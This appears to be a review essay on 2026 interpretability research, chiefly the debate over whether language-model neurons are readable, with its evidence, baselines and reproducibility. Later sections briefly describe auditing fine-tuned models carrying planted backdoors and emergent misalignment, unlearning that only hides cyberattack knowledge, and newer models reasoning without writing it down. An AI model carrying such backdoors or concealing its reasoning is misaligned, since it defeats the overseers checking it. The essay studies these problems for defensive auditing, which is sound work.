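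### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may make tools that read a model's internals look better than they are. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It found that their success varied greatly with how researchers had planted the behaviour, even when the behaviour was equally strong.

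Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore tested tools on behaviour that arose naturally. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and predicted whether an edit like this would change the behaviour, either from the text alone or with activation oracles, SAEs or a tool that describes activations in words.

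None of the three tools improved its predictions for either Gemma or a smaller Qwen model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't benefit from them either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that current tools bring agents no clear gains, but it relies on this same work, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Karvonen and colleagues have a good explanation for the contrast with auditing games. A planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept that isn't in the prompt, so an agent can look for what doesn't belong. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt. The tools' descriptions almost always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but rarely connected them. For the tool that describes activations in words, an explicit statement that one caused the other appeared in only 0.6% of the cases where it was true.

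The study excludes steering and activation patching because an agent that could change the model would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Karvonen and colleagues also don't know how well anyone could do with the information the agent had. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the study measured how much the tools helped the agent, but not the value of the information in the tools' output. One way to estimate that value would be to train one predictor on conversations alone and another on conversations plus tool output. If the second did better on new cases, the tool output contained useful information that the agent missed.

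Such tools are often defended as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then check by other means. Even a correct hypothesis has little practical value, though, if an investigator would have thought of it anyway. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the tool that describes activations in words had suggested a hypothesis. In one of them, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In all four cases, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone, although the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes and may have unintentionally given hints.

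## How does the 2026 claim that neurons are readable fare on these criteria?

Researchers train SAEs and build activation oracles largely because they expect a model's own neurons to be too tangled to read. In October 2026, someone who had helped create that expectation argued that it was wrong. More evidence followed within weeks, as did objections to almost every part of the claim, so the dispute is a good case for trying out the criteria.

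### The neuron that responded to cats and cars

The dispute centres on a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported that this neuron responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

Most researchers came to accept superposition as the explanation. In this theory, a network with more concepts than neurons represents them as overlapping directions, and unrelated concepts can share neurons because they rarely occur together. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023), an explainer for general readers, illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts.

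One way to do that is to space the five directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If "dog" is (1, 0), the next concept, say "tax", is

(cos 72°, sin 72°) ≈ (0.31, 0.95)

The first neuron is then fully active for dogs and partly active for tax. The two neurons together still distinguish the concepts, as long as few are present at once. But training could have placed the five concepts around the circle in any order, so it is arbitrary that dogs and tax share a neuron. A researcher would have to separate the concepts before studying them, which is the purpose of an SAE.

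In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argued that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. In his new account, the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car share. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

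His alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron begins with one concept and branches into related ones as training continues. For example, one neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Unlike in superposition, these concepts are connected, but someone who saw only the first and last steps might conclude that the neuron combined two unrelated things.

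Cammarata's experiments on image models are better evidence than the V shape. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. He retrained the network with architectural improvements that researchers had since developed for other reasons, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. The model's size and training data stayed the same. If a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated concepts to share neurons, the retrained network should have had the same problem.

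He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small ones had broad neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. If the networks used superposition, we would expect the small ones to have more neurons that respond to unrelated things. These results depend on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret, and they don't rule out superposition elsewhere. InceptionV1 sorts pictures into about 1,000 categories, and a language model has to represent far more concepts.

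### What a pole is

For language models, Cammarata counts "poles" instead of neurons. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(g) × u

Here g acts as a gate, and SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)) is close to g when g is large and positive and close to zero when g is large and negative. The other number, u, can be positive or negative, so when the gate is open the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector, so these two extremes push the model in opposite directions. They are called the neuron's poles, and they can have different functions.

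In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

Cammarata warns that the figures depend on where he draws several lines, above all on how many weak activations he counts. One neuron, for example, activates strongly for Donald Trump and weakly for people connected with him and for MAGA hats. When Cammarata looked only at strong activations in some smaller samples, about 97% of what he saw was not an arbitrary mixture. He would have preferred to give no overall score, but early readers wanted at least a rough number.

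### Goodfire's companion paper

A technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into many blocks and runs only a few of them for each token. They wanted to know whether most of a neuron's effect comes from a small part of its activity, whether that part has only a few functions, and whether a written description can predict it.

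They began by ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2.00, for example, it would have risen to about 2.06, and the model would have given the correct token a probability about 6% lower on average. That is a small increase for removing so many activations. But a rare ability could be badly damaged with little effect on the average loss over ordinary text, and removing weak activations will do little harm in any network where a few activations are much larger than the rest. The result narrows down what a description has to explain, but it doesn't show that an explanation exists.

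Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused the strong activations and which later parts of the model used them. They then grouped contexts with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for instance, responds mainly to Colorado but also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

Grouping contexts by their connections is better than asking whether the texts look alike, because texts that look unrelated to a person may cause the same computation. The number of modes still depends on how similar two contexts must be to count as the same mode, just as Sun could find one circuit or five for addition by moving a threshold. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

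They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in four ways:

- detection: a second model reads the description and judges whether the neuron is active in a passage
- mode classification: matching activations to the neuron's modes
- simulation: a model predicts the neuron's activation token by token, and the predictions replace the real values
- input synthesis: writing new text that activates the neuron strongly

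Detection was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text. That is an easy comparison, because a judge who knows only that a neuron is about Colorado can rule out most random passages. Passages about Utah or skiing would be a harder test. The 95% accuracy also doesn't mean that 95% of detections would be right in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 1% of passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time about both kinds of passage. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of the flagged passages would strongly activate the neuron.

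The simulation test is more demanding because it measures the effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues found that ablating a neuron made the model's predictions worse, and that the simulated activations undid 73% of the recoverable damage. This result applies only where the neuron is highly active, so a description could pass while leaving out what the neuron does the rest of the time, although the ablation results suggest that this matters less on average.

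Input synthesis produced text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This tests whether a description predicts a neuron's response to new inputs, provided the writer relies on the description and can't simply try sentences until one works. But it can't show whether the description omits something else the neuron responds to. A paragraph full of references to Colorado could strongly activate a neuron described as responding to Colorado, whether or not that neuron also responds to tornadoes.

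### Looking at what neurons add

Two posts from Anthropic's Fellows Program on 23 November took a different approach. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) set out to answer three objections to studying neurons. They focused on what each neuron adds to the model's output rather than on which texts activate it.

One objection to the claim is that a neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap show that such a neuron can still have the same output for each input. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It does this when its activation is negative. An existing automatic description of the neuron, based on when it is active, doesn't mention the name.

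In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is good evidence against the strong version of superposition. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron used for both cats and cars would add something of each whenever it was active, and other neurons would have to cancel the part that didn't belong. However, they read the output vectors with a tool called the J-lens, so they could miss a second concept that it doesn't reveal. Even at 1%, if 2,000 neurons contributed to one token, about 20 of them would be adding a mixture of concepts.

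Another objection is that the model's internal code seems to change from one layer to the next. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

The last objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, was largely correct. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, which fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that many layers can store the same fact. But the neurons they changed generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still read how the model recalled it.

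### Could a loose description fit any neuron?

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda found the essay interesting but thought it defined a single meaning too loosely. Several of Cammarata's examples still looked polysemantic to him.

Recursive generalisation shows the danger clearly, because a short chain of associations can connect almost any two concepts. If the neuron in InceptionV1 had belonged to a language model, someone could have explained it as a cat neuron that branched into jaguars and then, through the car brand Jaguar, into cars, without mentioning a V shape. Explanations that are this easy to construct need evidence beyond their plausibility.

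Cammarata has some evidence of that kind. He describes watching neurons grow during training. If a neuron grows through a chain of associations, it should respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself", and that prediction can fail. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, quotes another good example. A neuron in a leading language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable to people. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses, using a fixed method that nobody could adjust to suit the theory, and found words with "pr" in them.

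The V-shape description has also passed some tests. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A researcher could separate the two explanations by testing the neuron on images of V shapes with no animal or car in them, and on photographs of cats in which no V is visible. The V-shape description also has to account for the cat legs in the original report.

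A simple control would show how much looseness affects the 90% figure. A researcher could make fake neurons by mixing the strongest examples of two randomly chosen ones, and ask the same judge whether each fake has one main job. Let f be the share of fakes that the judge accepts, and t the true share of poles with one job. If the judge always recognises a real single job, then

observed share = t + (1 − t) × f

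If the judge accepts 20% of the fakes, an observed 90% means the true share is about 88%. If it accepts 80% of them, the true share is 50%. Without a value for f, readers can't tell how impressive the 90% is.

Tigges and colleagues partly address this problem by using random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of activations, as baselines. This comparison tests whether neurons are better units of study than other ways of dividing up the same activations. Researchers still need to compare a detection score of 95% with the score from a network with random weights before treating it as evidence of what the model learned.

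Potts objected that many examples can't replace a rigorous evaluation. This objection applies more to the October essay than to the November paper, which tested whether descriptions predict what neurons do.

### From 1.7% to 90%

Much of the excitement came from the rise in the share of interpretable neurons from about 1.7% to 90%. The lower figure comes from a project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, which used language models to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. By the project's most generous measure, roughly 5,200 of them were interpretable. *I Can See Everything* rightly points out that the two percentages are not directly comparable.

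The 2023 project tested how well a written description predicted a neuron's activations, while the 2026 audit tested whether a pole has one main job. A neuron with one job could fail the first test and pass the second, because it can still get a poor description, especially from the weaker models available in 2023. The two studies also examined different models and counted different units. A neuron that responded to French cities at one pole and tax law at the other would count as two successes in an audit of poles, but might be classed as polysemantic in an audit of neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole.

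Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and took a random sample of 500 neurons.

| Audit | Model | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with a description that predicted their activity | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning | about 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | about 90% |

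With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, too small to account for the jump from 1.7% to 70%. The model's weights haven't changed since 2019, so the increase must come from better tools, a different question or a more lenient standard. Separating these would require scoring the new descriptions by the 2023 method. The gap between 70% and 90% may mean that newer models have more readable neurons, as Cammarata believes, but the change from neurons to poles could account for some of it.

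### What was already known

The cat-and-car neuron was observed earlier, and only its interpretation is new. Recursive generalisation isn't entirely new either, since Cammarata traces it to a neglected part of a 2021 paper he worked on. He adds evidence from networks at different stages of training and with different architectures.

Other researchers had already begun to return to neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model as SAE features. This let them trace circuits through neurons without first training a second network. Tigges and colleagues cite this work's predecessors and others going back to 2021, and present their own paper as part of a growing literature.

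Whether the essay was news therefore depended on the reader. A month before it appeared, *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide for general readers, still reported that researchers had looked for a one-to-one match between neurons and concepts and found that nothing like it existed. Readers who believed that had good reason to be surprised by the essay, while those who already knew the work on neurons had less reason to change their minds. An anonymous OpenAI employee wrote that the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history, but Nanda thought it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

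The newest part may be the challenge to the original evidence for superposition. The 2020 paper included a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. Researchers may have found no others only because they stopped tracing neurons and turned to SAEs, so losing this famous example doesn't refute the theory. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic also built small artificial networks in which, according to their summary on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the origins of polysemanticity "can be fully understood". Those networks show that superposition can happen, but how common it is in large models remains an open question.

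### Other models and other text

The claim covers more models than most interpretability findings. Cammarata and his colleagues have looked at versions of InceptionV1, GPT-2 XL, two Qwen models and the much larger Kimi K3, and Shone and Dunlap's example comes from Llama. Cammarata reports similar results for ordinary and mixture-of-experts models. These models come from different developers and vary widely in size, which makes them a much better test of generalisation than a hundred training seeds of one design.

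However, the tests differ from model to model. The 73% simulation score is for one Qwen model, the 1% figure is from the Fellows' work, and the 90% figure is from a preliminary audit of another Qwen model. The evidence that neurons are often readable has generalised well, although none of the individual figures has.

The choice of text has had less attention. On LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which prompts and documents Goodfire had used, since the purpose of the research is to anticipate what models will do in unfamiliar situations. The post lists kinds of text that it would like to see tested:

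- patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated puzzle
- random words strung together
- odd tokens that are known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset, which is a good reason to run these tests. A neuron that seems to be about Colorado in ordinary web text might have another role in a jailbreak. Shone and Dunlap look at outputs, which should reduce the problem because the output vector stays the same whatever the text. Some of the problem remains, because later layers may use the same vector differently in a different context.

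The LessWrong post also proposes a simple check of whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Karvonen and colleagues found that three other tools for reading activations failed this kind of test on natural behaviour. Someone could repeat their experiment with neuron descriptions.

### What other teams can check

All the language models that these studies name are open, so other researchers can run them and measure the same neurons. Goodfire has also put an atlas of neurons online and lets readers browse the retrained image model. Everyone who downloads a model gets the same neurons with the same numbers, whereas retraining an SAE can produce different features. A critic can therefore look up the neuron in layer 28 and check whether it adds "John". This advantage over SAEs applies only to the units, because two teams could still describe the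 same neuron differently.

The 90% figure is harder to reproduce because it depends on judgements as well as measurements. Another team would need the list of sampled poles, the examples the judge saw for each, the cut-off for weak activations, and the rule for deciding when two meanings are related enough to count as one. Ideally, two people would apply the rule separately to the same poles and report how often they agreed.

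The companion paper is not an independent check on the essay, since Cammarata is one of its authors. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. Shone and Dunlap work outside the company and used different methods, so their results are more independent. Their tests of related claims, such as whether neurons add unrelated concepts, make the general idea more credible, but they didn't recount the poles in Qwen3-32B. Arora and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICML 2026, reached their conclusion about sparsity months before the essay came out, so its publicity can't have influenced them.

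### Which baselines did neurons beat?

Shone and Dunlap's other post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons based on the passages that most activated them, their automatically generated descriptions and their outputs. This method needs no labelled examples or further training.

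The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful when nobody has collected examples yet. A developer who already has a few hundred labelled examples would usually do better with a classifier.

Each neuron adds a fixed vector when it is active, and the researchers steered the models by adding that vector by hand. This changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. That is a better result than SAE features achieved in AxBench, but prompting beat the trained methods there, so matching those methods doesn't show that a developer should steer with neurons instead of a prompt. Successful steering also doesn't confirm what the neuron represents.

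Comparing neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Some of the fine-tuned models had backdoors, which are behaviours that a secret trigger sets off, and some had emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely. An auditor needs the weights of both models for this comparison, which rules out most outsiders. Researchers had planted the behaviours, so the results may not carry over to problems that arise on their own.

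Shone and Dunlap's work on unlearning is closest to what Orgad and colleagues mean by actionable. Developers use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, in this case knowledge about cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and they used neurons to help show how. A developer relying on such a method to make an open model safe would have good reason to reconsider releasing it.

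None of this shows that readable neurons would make a whole model predictable. Nanda worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have the complete picture. In the example that Hindustan Times gives, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Descriptions of single neurons leave out such combinations, and there are a great many of them. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form

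307,200 × 307,199 / 2 ≈ 47 billion

pairs, before anyone considers groups of three. Most pairs won't matter, and tracing the connections, as Tigges and colleagues and Arora and colleagues do, can show which ones do in a given context. It can't show that no dangerous combination exists in contexts that nobody has tried.

Cammarata is more hopeful. He expects each explained neuron to narrow the possible explanations of its neighbours, as filled-in words do in a crossword. He therefore thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than searching for one vague concept such as deception. He calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

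Anthropic's interpretability team has moved the other way. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but had turned over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's reasons included the need to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour, and evidence that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The shift began before Cammarata's essay appeared, so it isn't a judgement on his claim.
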